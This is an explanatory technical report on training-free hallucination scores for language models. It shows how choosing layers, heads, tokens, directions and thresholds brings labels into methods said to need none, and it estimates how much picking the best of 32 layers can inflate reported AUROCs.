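# How layer and token choices bring labels into training-free hallucination scores

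## What is a training-free hallucination score, and what does its formula leave open?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and some of that text is fluent but false. Researchers call such output a hallucination. In question answering the term usually means a wrong answer, and in summarization it means a statement that the source document does not support. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) covers both by counting a text as hallucinated when it contains at least one false or unsupported claim.

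Hallucination detection is the task of flagging such texts automatically. Some detectors look up outside documents, some ask the model the same question many times and compare the answers, and some use numbers the model computes while producing its output. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, sorts detectors by whether they need access to the text alone, the token probabilities, or the model's internal states.

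A training-free hallucination score is a number that a fixed formula computes from a model's internal states, with no classifier to train. The other broad kind of detector that uses internal states is the supervised probe, a small classifier trained on the internal states of answers already labeled correct or hallucinated.

A training-free score avoids two problems: labels cost money, because a person or a second model has to judge every answer, and a probe trained on one language model generally cannot be used on another. But someone still has to choose which of the model's dozens of layers to use, which tokens to use, and whether a high value means a hallucination is more or less likely. Any setting that the formula leaves open is a free choice. The easiest way to settle a free choice is to try several options and keep the one that agrees best with labeled answers, but this uses the labels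 that the score was meant to avoid.

### Tokens, layers, hidden states and heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every token's vector. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. Llama-2-7B, a 2023 Meta model that is a common test model in this literature, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A text of 50 tokens therefore produces 1,600 hidden states, or about 6.5 million numbers, which a training-free score has to reduce to one.

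Attention heads in each layer move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns non-negative weights, which add up to 1, to that token and all earlier ones. It uses these weights to mix information from those positions into the token's vector. The head's attention map is the table of these weights, with one row per token. Entries above the diagonal are zero because a token cannot draw on later tokens, and each diagonal entry is a token's weight on itself. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 attention maps for a single text.

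Researchers can collect all this without having the model write anything. They feed it a prompt and a finished answer and record its internal states, a procedure called teacher forcing. The answer may come from a different model. For example, *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) runs GPT-4's answers through Llama-2-7B to score them, since GPT-4's internal states are not public.

### AUROC

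Papers on detection mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

Suppose a score gives three hallucinated answers the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The AUROC is the fraction of the nine pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer in which the hallucinated answer scores higher, with ties counting as half. The 0.9 is higher than all three correct scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score leaves the AUROC at 0.78, while multiplying every score by −1 reverses the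 order and gives 2/9, or 0.22.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector needs one to decide which answers to flag. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example catches two of the three hallucinations and raises one false alarm. With 0.35, it catches all three and raises the same false alarm. Accuracy and F1, two other common measures, depend on the threshold.

AUROC does need labels, because counting winning pairs requires knowing which answers are wrong. In its main experiments, *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) labels an answer correct if its wording overlaps enough with a reference answer, or if a separate model finds the two close enough in meaning. Li and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini judge each answer.

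### Supervised probes

The plainest probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in a hidden state *h* by a weight, adds the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(hallucinated) = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Training means adjusting *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. For one layer of Llama-2-7B, *w* and *b* together contain 4,097 numbers. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network instead of the regression. Training changes only the probe, not the language model.

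A researcher can use more than one probe. *EnsemHalDet* (2026), a detector for models that handle images as well as text, has one logistic regression for each head in each layer and another for each layer's hidden states. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, that would be 1,056 probes.

### EigenScore

EigenScore is the formula that Chen and colleagues proposed in *INSIDE*. It rests on the idea that a model will give much the same answer every time when it has learned a fact, and a scatter of answers when it has not. The procedure samples K answers to one question (they use K = 10) and takes one vector per answer from one layer, either the hidden state of the answer's last token or the average over its tokens. From the K vectors it computes a K × K covariance matrix C, whose entry for two answers is large when their vectors rise and fall together across the coordinates. It then adds a small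 constant α to the diagonal, takes the logarithm of the determinant and divides by K:

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(C + αI) = the average of log λ over the K eigenvalues λ of C + αI

Here I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues measure how far the answers spread along K independent directions. Ten identical answers spread along only one direction, so nine eigenvalues of C are zero. The determinant of C is then zero and has no logarithm, so the formula includes the constant α to prevent this.

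Chen and colleagues print the eigenvalues for several questions. When they asked LLaMA-7B which team has won the most Stanley Cups, it kept answering the Detroit Red Wings. The largest eigenvalue was 5.23 and the other nine were 0.001, the value of α. The base-10 logarithms are 0.72 for the largest and −3 for each of the others. They add up to −26.28 and average −2.63, the score in the paper. When asked where the body best absorbs iron, the model variously answered the liver, the small intestine and fatty tissue. Seven eigenvalues were above 0.001, and the score was −1.40.

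The Red Wings answer is wrong (the Montreal Canadiens hold the record). For another question in the same set, about the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor, the model gave the correct answer, "electors", every time, and the score was also −2.63. EigenScore therefore can't distinguish an error that the model repeats consistently from a correct answer that it repeats consistently.

### Hidden Score and Attention Score

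Sriramanan and colleagues wanted scores that work on a single answer. For the Hidden Score they run the prompt and answer through the model together, *m* tokens in all, and set the *m* hidden states from one layer side by side as the columns of a matrix H:

Hidden Score = (1/m) log det(HᵀH) = (2/m) (log σ₁ + log σ₂ + … + log σₘ)

where the σ's are the singular values of H. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, read this as the log volume of the slanted box whose edges are the hidden states. Two tokens are enough to see it. If their hidden states both have length 2 and stand at a right angle, they span an area of 4; the determinant is the area squared, 16, and the score is half of ln 16, or 1.39. If the angle shrinks to 30 degrees the area falls to 2 and the score to 0.69. The expectation is that hallucinated text gives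 a larger volume, with hidden states that point in more varied directions.

The Attention Score applies the same operation to attention maps, where it becomes much cheaper. The determinant of a matrix with zeros above the diagonal is the product of its diagonal entries, so the log-determinant is just a sum of logarithms. With *n* heads in the layer:

Attention Score = the average of log A(j, j) over all *m* tokens j and all *n* heads, where A is a head's attention map

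For a three-token text and a single head with diagonal entries 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the natural logarithms are 0, −0.69 and −1.39, and the score is −0.69. The first entry is always 1 because the first token can attend only to itself. Yeats and colleagues describe the score informally as how much each token attends to itself, and hallucinations are supposed to score higher.

Sriramanan and colleagues compare two versions of an article about a dinosaur documentary, a true one that names it "The Ballad of Big Al" and a false one that names it "The Song of Big Al". Averaged over the heads of an intermediate layer of Llama-2-7B, the log-diagonal over the title is −5.85 in the true version and −5.42 in the false one. Converted back to weights, roughly 0.3% of a token's attention goes to itself in the true version and 0.4% in the false one, so the signal is present in this pair but small.

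Newer scores follow the same pattern. The D-Score of Raimondi and colleagues takes the singular values of H at one layer and counts how many are within a factor τ of the largest. If the singular values are 10, 6, 3 and 0.5, the D-Score is 2 with τ = 2 and 3 with τ = 4. Because it uses ratios, the D-Score avoids one problem with the Hidden Score, which rises whenever the hidden states get longer, whatever their directions.

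### What the formulas leave open

These formulas have no weights to learn, but each still requires several choices before it can produce a score.

- The layer. All four scores work on one layer at a time, and cost does not narrow the choice. Sriramanan and colleagues computed the Attention Score at all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B in 0.22 seconds per text, and the Hidden Score in 2.72.
- The head. Averaging over all heads is one option for the Attention Score. Reading a single head is another, and so is any subset.
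- The tokens. EigenScore needs one vector per answer, and Wang and colleagues list the usual candidates: the last generated token, the last prompt token, the token where the exact answer sits, the average over tokens, and their own proposal, the end of the first sentence. (The last prompt token is no use to EigenScore, since it is the same for all K answers.) The Hidden Score and Attention Score can run over the prompt and answer together or over the answer only. If the prompt has 300 tokens and the answer 20, that decides whether the answer makes up 6% of the average or all of it.
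- The window. An average over a long text can bury a short false phrase. Sriramanan and colleagues deal with this, for a score built on output probabilities, by sliding a window along the text and keeping the highest value. The same trick works for the Attention Score, and then the window needs a length.
- The constants. These are α in EigenScore and τ in the D-Score. The Hidden Score formula has none, but it breaks down when a text has more tokens than a hidden state has coordinates, and an implementation then has to add one.
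- The direction, meaning whether a high score counts as a sign of hallucination or of correctness.
- The threshold, for anyone who wants a yes-or-no detector.

EigenScore also requires choosing the number of sampled answers and the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. Two versions can apply the same formula to quite different vectors. Chen and colleagues' main version uses the last token's vector from a middle layer, and a variant they test for comparison averages the token vectors in the last layer.

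Some of these apparent technicalities matter. Changing α, for example, can reorder questions and so change the AUROC. With α = 0.001, Chen and colleagues' printed eigenvalues give −1.40 for the iron question and −1.41 for a question about the second book in a fantasy series. With α = 0.01, the scores are −1.07 and −1.01, so the two questions swap places. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the AUROC, because it rescales every score by the same factor, but a threshold taken from code that uses a different base would no longer work. The Red Wings answers, for instance, score −2.63 in base 10 and −6.05 with natural logarithms.

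The choice of direction, meaning whether a high or a low score indicates hallucination, matters most, since the wrong one turns a good detector into a bad one. Yeats and colleagues built answers that were wrong in different ways and ran them through Llama-3.1-8B. On multiplication questions, the Hidden Score had an AUROC of 0.92 on answers that were far off the true value. On incoherent answers, which repeated the response several times with a different number each time, its AUROC was 0.00 at every layer. With the sign flipped, it would have separated those answers from correct ones almost perfectly. The Attention Score behaved the same way. So the direction that suits one kind of hallucination can be backwards for another, and the theory behind the formula does not determine which kind a given dataset contains.

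The number of combinations grows quickly. The table gives the count for a modest grid on a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. The grid has three values of α and three window settings (no window, or one of two lengths), and it uses each head alone or the average of all 32.

| Free choice | EigenScore | Hidden Score | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Head | – | – | 33 |
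| Tokens | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Window | – | 3 | 3 |
| Constant | 3 | – | – |
| Direction | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Combinations | 768 | 384 | 12,672 |

These choices give 13,824 detectors from three formulas, before anyone sets a threshold. The detectors are far from independent, because each layer only adds to the vectors it receives, so neighboring layers tend to give related scores, and flipping the direction only mirrors an existing result. But the count is also conservative, since allowing any subset of heads instead of 33 options would give more than four billion possibilities per layer.

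### Fitting weights and picking settings

Labels can enter a detector through fitting or picking. Fitting uses labels to adjust weights, as in a supervised probe. Picking uses them to choose among finished detectors, for example by computing the AUROC of the Attention Score at each of the 32 layers and keeping the layer with the highest. Picking changes no weights, and in this example the labels determine only the index of a layer.

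Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, compare the original Attention Score, which combines the log-determinants of all heads with equal weight, with a logistic regression that learned a weight for each log-determinant from labeled answers. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, the equal-weight version had an AUROC of 0.532, barely above chance, and the fitted version had 0.842. Part of that gap comes from keeping the heads separate, but without labels there would be no way to know how to weight them.

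Using labels to pick a setting is a milder use of them than training a probe. Recording which of 32 layers won takes 5 bits, and recording one of the 12,672 Attention Score settings takes fewer than 14, while a probe with 4,097 weights can fit far more of the chance patterns in a set of labeled answers. Still, the two uses differ less than the term "training-free" suggests. Someone who uses labels to pick a layer, a direction and a threshold has trained a very small classifier, known as a decision stump, which has one feature, one cutoff and a rule for which side is positive. Its formula has no weights, but the choice of layer, direction and threshold depends on the labels.

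Supervised probes usually involve both uses. After fitting a probe at every layer, a researcher still has to decide which layer's probe to keep.

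## Where do labels enter methods that are said to need none?

Summary tables rarely show when researchers used labels to pick a layer. The benchmark by Li and colleagues has a "Training / fitting" column, which covers anything their implementation trains, fits or calibrates on top of the language model. The column correctly lists EigenScore as "No", but it leaves out the choice of layer because a layer index is not trained. To find out how researchers chose a layer, head or threshold, one has to read each paper's implementation details, and often its appendices.

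Researchers settle free choices in four main ways, listed here roughly by how directly labels decide the setting.

- Fixed in advance. They take a value from earlier work or a rule of thumb and use it for every model and dataset.
- Fixed after trials on the same benchmarks. They compare several values on datasets for which they also report results, then adopt one value across those datasets.
- Picked on a validation set. They set aside some labeled answers, keep the value that does best on them, and report results on other answers.
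- Picked on the test data. They compute the result for every value on the test answers and report the best one.

If the layer and token are fixed in advance, a new user needs no labels, and the published AUROC is a fair guide to what that user will get on similar data. If researchers choose them on a validation set, the AUROC is still fair, but the user needs labeled answers too. If researchers choose on the test data, the published AUROC is that of the oracle layer, the one that scores best on the labeled test answers. Nobody knows beforehand which layer that is. The AUROC may then include some selection inflation, the part of a result that comes from keeping the best of several tries on the same data. Choosing one value through trials on the same benchmarks also uses test labels, but that value has to serve many datasets, so it can't fit any of them closely.

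These categories apply to single choices, and most papers fall into more than one.

### Settings fixed in advance

Chen and colleagues compute EigenScore at layer int(L/2), where L is the number of layers and int rounds down. This is layer 16 for LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B, which have 32 layers, and layer 20 for LLaMA-13B, which has 40. In the main experiments they also use the same token, α and number of sampled answers for every model and dataset. They tried between 5 and 40 answers per question on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and concluded that 20 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and computation, but they used 10 for the main results. They would probably have used 20 if they had tuned the score to its benchmarks.

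Even this formula does not fully settle which layer to use. A figure caption in the same paper gives the middle layer of LLaMA-7B as 17, while the formula gives 16, probably because one count includes the token vectors that enter the first layer.

Rules of thumb for choosing layers and tokens usually come from earlier work that used labels. Chen and colleagues justify EigenScore's use of the last token by citing Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who in 2023 trained classifiers on a model's hidden states for statements labeled true or false. Those labels came from other data, so they don't inflate EigenScore's results on question answering. Applying the score to a new model requires no labels.

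Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detectors instead read hidden states at 60, 70, 80 and 85 percent of the model's depth. For the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, these are layers 48, 56, 64 and 68, all deeper than the layer 40 given by the int(L/2) formula. The two researchers add that these depths were "confirmed" in an appendix. They would presumably have changed the depths if the check had failed, so there is little difference between fixing a value in advance and trying it out first.

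### Settings fixed after trials on the same benchmarks

Chen and colleagues also tested layer and token choices for EigenScore. They computed its AUROC at different layers of LLaMA-7B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and layers near the middle did clearly better than the shallowest and last ones. The last token's vector in the middle layer also beat the average over all tokens in the last layer. CoQA is one of the four benchmarks in their main results, and it is unclear from this comparison whether they chose the middle layer before or after seeing these results. Either way, they then used one formula for three models and four datasets.

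A smaller choice in the same paper looks more like the result of a trial. Chen and colleagues clip extreme values in the hidden states before computing EigenScore, and they tested three ways of setting the cutoffs on CoQA and Natural Questions. Taking the cutoffs from a running store of recent token vectors worked best, with an AUROC of 0.804 on CoQA and 0.765 on Natural Questions, against 0.799 and 0.753 for the next-best method. The main results use the running store.

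The effect can be larger in *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), which trains a classifier on unlabeled answers. The method collects a language model's answers, takes one hidden state from each, subtracts the mean, and finds the *k* directions along which these vectors vary most. An answer scores high if its vector reaches far along those directions. Answers above a cutoff T are treated as hallucinated and the others as correct, and these guesses, known as pseudo-labels, are used to train a small neural network. HaloScope is therefore not a training-free score, but the paper also presents it as a way around labeling, and it leaves similar choices open.

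One choice is where inside a layer to read the vector. Du and colleagues compared the outputs of the whole layer, the attention step, and the feedforward step that follows it. They used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and TyDiQA, a reading comprehension set. On LLaMA-2-7B, the whole-layer output did best on both datasets. On OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, the feedforward output did best, with 0.732 on TruthfulQA and 0.810 on TyDiQA, against 0.690 and 0.757 for the whole layer.

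They then used the better place for each model family in their main results. The best scores in this comparison match the main results to the last digit, so the comparison must have used the test answers. If they had read OPT in the same place as LLaMA, HaloScope would still have comfortably beaten the best competing method on TruthfulQA (0.639). On TyDiQA, its lead over the best competitor (0.753) would have shrunk from 0.057 to 0.004.

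Researchers can also use trials to select a rule for choosing a value, instead of the value itself. Wang and colleagues, who write that principled methods for choosing layers "are still lacking", tested several criteria for choosing a layer automatically and then proposed a new one. Their criterion needs no labels to run on a new dataset, but they judged it by how close it came to the best layer, which can only be identified with labels.

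### Settings picked on a validation set

Du and colleagues chose HaloScope's other settings (the layer, *k* and T) on 100 validation questions from each benchmark. They also set aside a quarter of the questions for testing and treated the remainder as unlabeled. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so that left about 510 to learn from. If they searched all 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B and the ten values of *k* plotted elsewhere in the paper, they had 320 combinations to choose from before considering T.

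The same paper compares HaloScope with a classifier trained on labeled answers and states that HaloScope "does not rely on any manual annotation". That can be true even though the layer is chosen using 100 labeled validation answers. In the paper's evaluation, an answer counts as truthful if its automatically computed similarity to a reference answer is high enough, so nobody had to grade the 100 answers by hand. But people wrote the reference answers. Anyone running HaloScope on questions without them would have to get 100 labels some other way or guess the layer.

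Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, are more explicit about this. They work on models that describe images, where the typical hallucination is an object that isn't in the picture. Whenever the model mentions an object, they ask it whether the object is there and combine the reply with the output of a linear classifier on the hidden state. They train the classifier on pseudo-labels derived from four fixed statistics of the hidden states.

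They call the method label-free and state that "Labels are used only to select layers on the development set". This set, also called a validation set, consists of 1,000 images from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and 160 from AMBER, a hallucination benchmark.

The 1,000 development images provide a lot of labels for choosing layers. Captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models the paper tests, mention about 1,660 objects in 500 COCO test images. At that rate, captions of the development images would contain about 3,300 labeled mentions, while the paper reports that a competing supervised method trained on "more than 4,000". The word "only" is slightly inaccurate because the paper also sets three constants of the classifier's training on the development data, presumably using the same labels.

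Their COCO test images exclude the development images. Their AMBER test covers all 1,004 images, including 260 they had used for development or to initialize the method, but they report reaching the same conclusions on the other 744 alone.

### TOHA's head selection, step by step

The clearest example of a choice made on a validation set is TOHA, a detector for models that answer from documents in the prompt. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) calls it "training-free". TOHA assumes that the model's attention should tie a faithful answer to the prompt more closely than an invented one.

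For one attention head, TOHA defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight between them. It sets all distances among prompt tokens to zero. It then connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens, using the connections with the smallest total length. Dividing that total by the number of answer tokens gives a value *d* between 0 and 1.

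Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first puts a weight of 0.7 on one prompt token, so its distance to the prompt is 0.3. The second puts 0.5 on another prompt token and 0.2 on the first answer token, which gives distances of 0.5 and 0.8. The shortest connection from both tokens to the prompt has length 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so *d* is 0.4. If the second token had put 0.9 on the first answer token, it could have connected through that token at a distance of 0.1, and *d* would have been 0.2.

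The formula so far is fixed and uses no labels. But Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, two of the models in the paper, have 1,024 attention heads each, and most of them are of little use for detecting hallucinations. TOHA uses a set of answers labeled hallucinated or grounded (supported by the prompt) to select heads.

1. Compute *d* for every head on every labeled answer.
2. For each head, take the average *d* over the hallucinated answers and subtract the average over the grounded ones. Call the difference Δ.
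3. Sort the heads by Δ, largest first.
4. For N = 1, 2, …, 10, average *d* over the top N heads and compute the AUROC of that average on the same labeled answers.
5. Keep the N with the highest AUROC.

The score of a new answer is the average of *d* over the N selected heads. For example, suppose the two best heads have Δ = 0.20 and 0.15. If the AUROC on the labeled data is 0.85 with the first head, 0.88 with both, and lower with any more, then N is 2 and TOHA does not use the other 1,022 heads.

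TOHA uses labels to choose which heads to include and how many. The labels also determine the direction, since a head with lower values on hallucinated answers gets a negative Δ and ranks at the bottom. TOHA fits no weights, so "training-free" is accurate in the usual sense. But the labels can influence the result a lot, since specifying a set of up to ten heads out of 1,024 can take 78 bits, compared with 5 bits for one of 32 layers.

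Bazarova and colleagues gave TOHA 100 labeled answers, tested it on a separate quarter of the data, and averaged the results over five random splits. They found that 50 labeled answers worked nearly as well. The AUROC in step 4 is too optimistic because it is measured on the same answers that ranked the heads, but this does not affect the published figures, which come from separate test answers.

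The baselines in the tables were not all tuned equally. EigenScore, for instance, ran at layer 16 throughout, because earlier work had found the most factual information in the middle layers.

TOHA also has a version that needs no labeled answers. Bazarova and colleagues noticed that the heads TOHA selects are often among the model's strongest copying heads, which repeat earlier text and which researchers can identify without hallucination labels. So they averaged *d* over the top four copying heads. On CoQA and MS MARCO, a set of questions with long answers, this lowered the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.12, depending on the model and dataset.

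A new user of this version needs no labels. But the idea of using copying heads came from looking at which heads had been selected using labels, on data that included those two benchmarks, so for the published results that choice was made after trials.

### Settings picked on the test data

Sriramanan and colleagues give a layer number with each Hidden Score and Attention Score result, and the layer varies between results. In an appendix on experimental details, they write that for both scores "we report the best of results obtained over all the layers". The table lists the layers and AUROCs for their tests on FAVA-Annotation, a dataset of model-written passages in which people marked errors by type.

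| Test | Hidden Score: layer | AUROC | Attention Score: layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, Llama-2-7B | 20 | 0.584 | 21 | 0.723 |
| All errors, Vicuna-7B | 15 | 0.582 | 19 | 0.717 |
| All errors, Llama-3-8B | 15 | 0.571 | 23 | 0.682 |
| Entity errors | 20 | 0.679 | 20 | 0.646 |
| Relation errors | 21 | 0.587 | 21 | 0.643 |
| Invented content | 20 | 0.805 | 20 | 0.752 |
| Subjective content | 15 | 0.563 | 21 | 0.671 |
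| Unverifiable content | 20 | 0.633 | 5 | 0.678 |

Each AUROC here comes from an oracle layer, chosen separately for each score, model and error type. The layer was evidently chosen for having the highest AUROC, and using a different measure could have led to a different layer. On all errors with Llama-2-7B, for example, the Attention Score at layer 19 catches 23.35% of the hallucinations while falsely flagging 5% of the correct passages. Layer 21, which the table uses, catches 14.97% at the same false-alarm rate but has a slightly higher AUROC.

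The entry for unverifiable content is the hardest to use in practice. A user would have to read the Attention Score at layer 5 for such content and at layer 20 or 21 for the rest, which means knowing what kind of error a passage contains before checking whether it contains one. The test on relation errors has only 50 passages, so a few of them could determine which layer performs best.

Picking the best layer also affects the comparison with other methods. On all errors with Llama-2-7B, the Attention Score has an AUROC of 0.723, which is the best result from 32 layers. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, has an AUROC of 0.532. It is computed from the model's output probabilities, so there is no layer to choose.

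How much of the gap comes from this choice of layer is a separate question, but layer 21 does not seem to have come out best just by chance. Sriramanan and colleagues report that layers 19 to 23 of Llama-2-7B all come close to the best result, and the best layers for the other two models, 19 and 23, fall in the same range. As a remedy, they suggest choosing the layer from a few labeled pairs of passages, which would make it a setting picked on a validation set.

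They treat the direction of perplexity similarly. They find that low perplexity points to entity errors and high perplexity to relation errors, and they recommend trying both signs for scores based on output probabilities. In their table, perplexity has an AUROC of 0.601 on entity errors and 0.581 on relation errors. They must have reversed the sign of the score for one error type to get both figures above 0.5, if those findings hold for the same passages.

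Chen and colleagues, who fix EigenScore's layer in advance, set one thing by looking at labels. In an appendix they report accuracy on TruthfulQA, and accuracy needs a threshold. They choose the one that maximizes the G-mean:

G-mean = √(TPR × (1 − FPR))

TPR is the share of hallucinations the detector catches, and FPR is the share of correct answers it wrongly flags. In the earlier example with three hallucinated and three correct answers, a threshold of 0.5 gives a TPR of 2/3, an FPR of 1/3 and a G-mean of 0.67. A threshold of 0.35 gives a TPR of 1, the same FPR and a G-mean of 0.82, so it is the better threshold by G-mean.

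Like the AUROC, the G-mean needs labels. Chen and colleagues mention no separate answers for choosing the threshold, so they probably used the ones on which they report accuracy. This matters little, because the threshold is a single number, they describe the rule as general rather than specific to EigenScore, and their main results are AUROCs, which don't depend on it. A user would still have to find a threshold, though. The best one for LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions was −1.74, which could not be guessed from the formula.

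Inference-Time Intervention, which uses 1,024 trained classifiers, reaches 83.3% accuracy on TruthfulQA, compared with at most 81.3% for EigenScore. Chen and colleagues point out that the 83.3% is the best result on the validation set.

### Where the authors disclose their choices

All of these authors disclose how they set the layer or the heads, though some do it more prominently than others.

| Method | Labels decided | Where the authors say so |
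|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | Threshold for accuracy | Appendix on TruthfulQA |
| Hidden Score, Attention Score | Layer, separately for each test | Appendix, with the layer next to each FAVA-Annotation result |
| HaloScope | Layer, *k* and T; place inside the layer | Implementation details; ablation study |
| TOHA | Heads and their number | Abstract (in general terms) and algorithm |
| CLOSE | Layers and some training constants | Analysis, method and setup sections |

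Bazarova and colleagues are the most open about using labels, since they mention "minimal annotated data" in the abstract and list the two labeled sets as inputs to the algorithm. Sriramanan and colleagues put the sentence about the best layer in an appendix, but the layer visibly changes from model to model in their main results on FAVA-Annotation. Their overview table marks the method as independent of training, which is correct because they define this as needing no training or fine-tuning of a model.

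Other researchers tend to omit these disclosures when they describe the method. For example, Li and colleagues list HaloScope under "Pseudo-label fitting". Bazarova and colleagues call it semi-supervised and add that it needs large volumes of unannotated outputs. Wang and Lai write that it finds directions for truthfulness without labels. All three describe how HaloScope trains its classifier, but none mentions the 100 validation questions used to choose which layer the classifier reads.

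## How far can picking the best layer lift a score that knows nothing?

A score that contains no information about hallucinations can still have an AUROC above 0.5 by chance on a finite test. Suppose a score gives random numbers to the three hallucinated and three correct answers in the earlier AUROC example. There are 20 equally likely ways to place the hallucinated answers in the ranking, and 4 of them give an AUROC of at least 7/9 (0.78), the value in that example. A random score therefore does at least that well one time in five. The best of four independent random scores does so 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), and the best of 32 almost always does.

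The same thing can happen when researchers compute a score at 32 layers and report the best result. Sriramanan and colleagues did this for LLM-Check, which consists of the Hidden Score, the Attention Score and a few scores based on output probabilities. Their tests have far more than six answers, so luck has less effect on the best result. The chance levels below were calculated for this report from the sample sizes in the papers, none of which reports them.

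### How much a useless score varies

Take n₁ hallucinated and n₀ correct answers, N in total, and rank them all from the lowest score to the highest.

1. If the score is useless, the hallucinated answers hold a random selection of n₁ of the ranks 1 to N.
2. The ranks 1 to N have a variance of (N² − 1)/12, so the sum of n₁ ranks drawn at random without replacement has a variance of n₁n₀(N + 1)/12.
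3. The AUROC equals this sum minus a constant, divided by n₁n₀. Its variance is therefore (N + 1)/(12n₁n₀).

The standard error, which is the typical distance from 0.5, is the square root of the variance:

Standard error of a useless score's AUROC = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12n₁n₀))

Sriramanan and colleagues used 167 hallucinated and 167 correct passages from FAVA-Annotation. With this many passages, the AUROC of a useless score closely follows a normal distribution centered on 0.5, with a standard error of √(335/334,668), or 0.032. At a layer fixed in advance, it would exceed 0.552 about one time in twenty.

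The standard error of a useless score depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, correct or wrong answers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on 200 trivia questions per model. None of the four reads hidden states or attention maps. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 12 questions correctly and Qwen2.5-3B only 5. With 12 correct and 188 wrong answers, the standard error is 0.086, slightly more than for a balanced set of 50 answers. With 5 correct answers it is 0.131. The paper's 95% confidence intervals, computed by resampling the questions, were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide.

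### The best of 32 useless layers

Suppose a score is useless at all 32 layers and the layers are independent of one another. The AUROC at each layer is then 0.5 plus 0.0316 times a standard normal variable (one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The largest of 32 such variables averages 2.07, so the best layer averages

0.5 + 2.07 × 0.0316 = 0.565

The true AUROC is 0.5 at every layer, so the selection inflation is 0.065. The inflation would be larger on Mittal and Mittal's trivia questions, where the best of 32 uninformative layers would have an average AUROC of about 0.68 for Llama and 0.77 for Qwen.

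The best of 32 independent useless layers exceeds an AUROC of 0.593 by luck one time in twenty. This is the "one-in-twenty level" in the tables below. We get it by finding the level that all 32 layers stay below 95% of the time, which means each one stays below it with probability 0.95^(1/32), or 0.9984. For a standard normal variable that level is 2.95, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.593.

An inflation of 0.065 is large compared with the differences between detectors on this dataset. For Llama-2-7B, Sriramanan and colleagues list seven detectors besides the Hidden Score and the Attention Score. Five of them, including perplexity and a Llama-2 model fine-tuned by other researchers to find errors, have AUROCs between 0.501 and 0.538. A useless score reported at its best layer would usually rank above all five.

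### LLM-Check's results next to chance

The table compares the published AUROCs for Llama-2-7B on FAVA-Annotation with those that 32 independent, uninformative layers would produce on the same number of passages. Half of the passages in each test contain hallucinations.

| Test | Passages | Average best of 32 useless layers | One-in-twenty level | Hidden Score | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
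| All errors | 334 | 0.565 | 0.593 | 0.584 | 0.723 |
| Entity errors | 374 | 0.562 | 0.588 | 0.679 | 0.646 |
| Subjective content | 182 | 0.589 | 0.626 | 0.563 | 0.671 |
| Unverifiable content | 174 | 0.591 | 0.629 | 0.633 | 0.678 |
| Invented content | 120 | 0.610 | 0.656 | 0.805 | 0.752 |
| Relation errors | 50 | 0.671 | 0.743 | 0.587 | 0.643 |

On all errors, the Attention Score's AUROC of 0.723 is seven standard errors above 0.5, which is too far for picking the best of 32 layers to explain. Picking the best layer may still have inflated it somewhat. Layers 19 to 23 all come close to the best result. If they all had a true AUROC of about 0.7, the standard error at each would be about 0.028, and picking the highest of the five would add about 0.03 on average. If a layer in this range had been fixed in advance, the AUROC would probably have been between 0.69 and 0.72.

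The Hidden Score's 0.584 on all errors could be due to chance, since the best of 32 independent useless layers would score at least that high about one time in nine. The other two models' similar results add little evidence because they come from the same 334 passages. But on entity errors and invented content, the Hidden Score is far above the level that chance would reach one time in twenty. It probably responds to some kinds of error, although its overall result is weak.

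The standard error for relation errors is 0.082, and both published results are lower than the average best result from 32 layers that are no better than chance. If those layers were independent, the best of them would score above the Attention Score's 0.643 about three times in four. The scores may still detect relation errors, because a test with 50 passages would often miss a real but modest signal. For example, a score with a true AUROC of 0.65 would be less than two standard errors above chance.

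### Related layers, free directions and single heads

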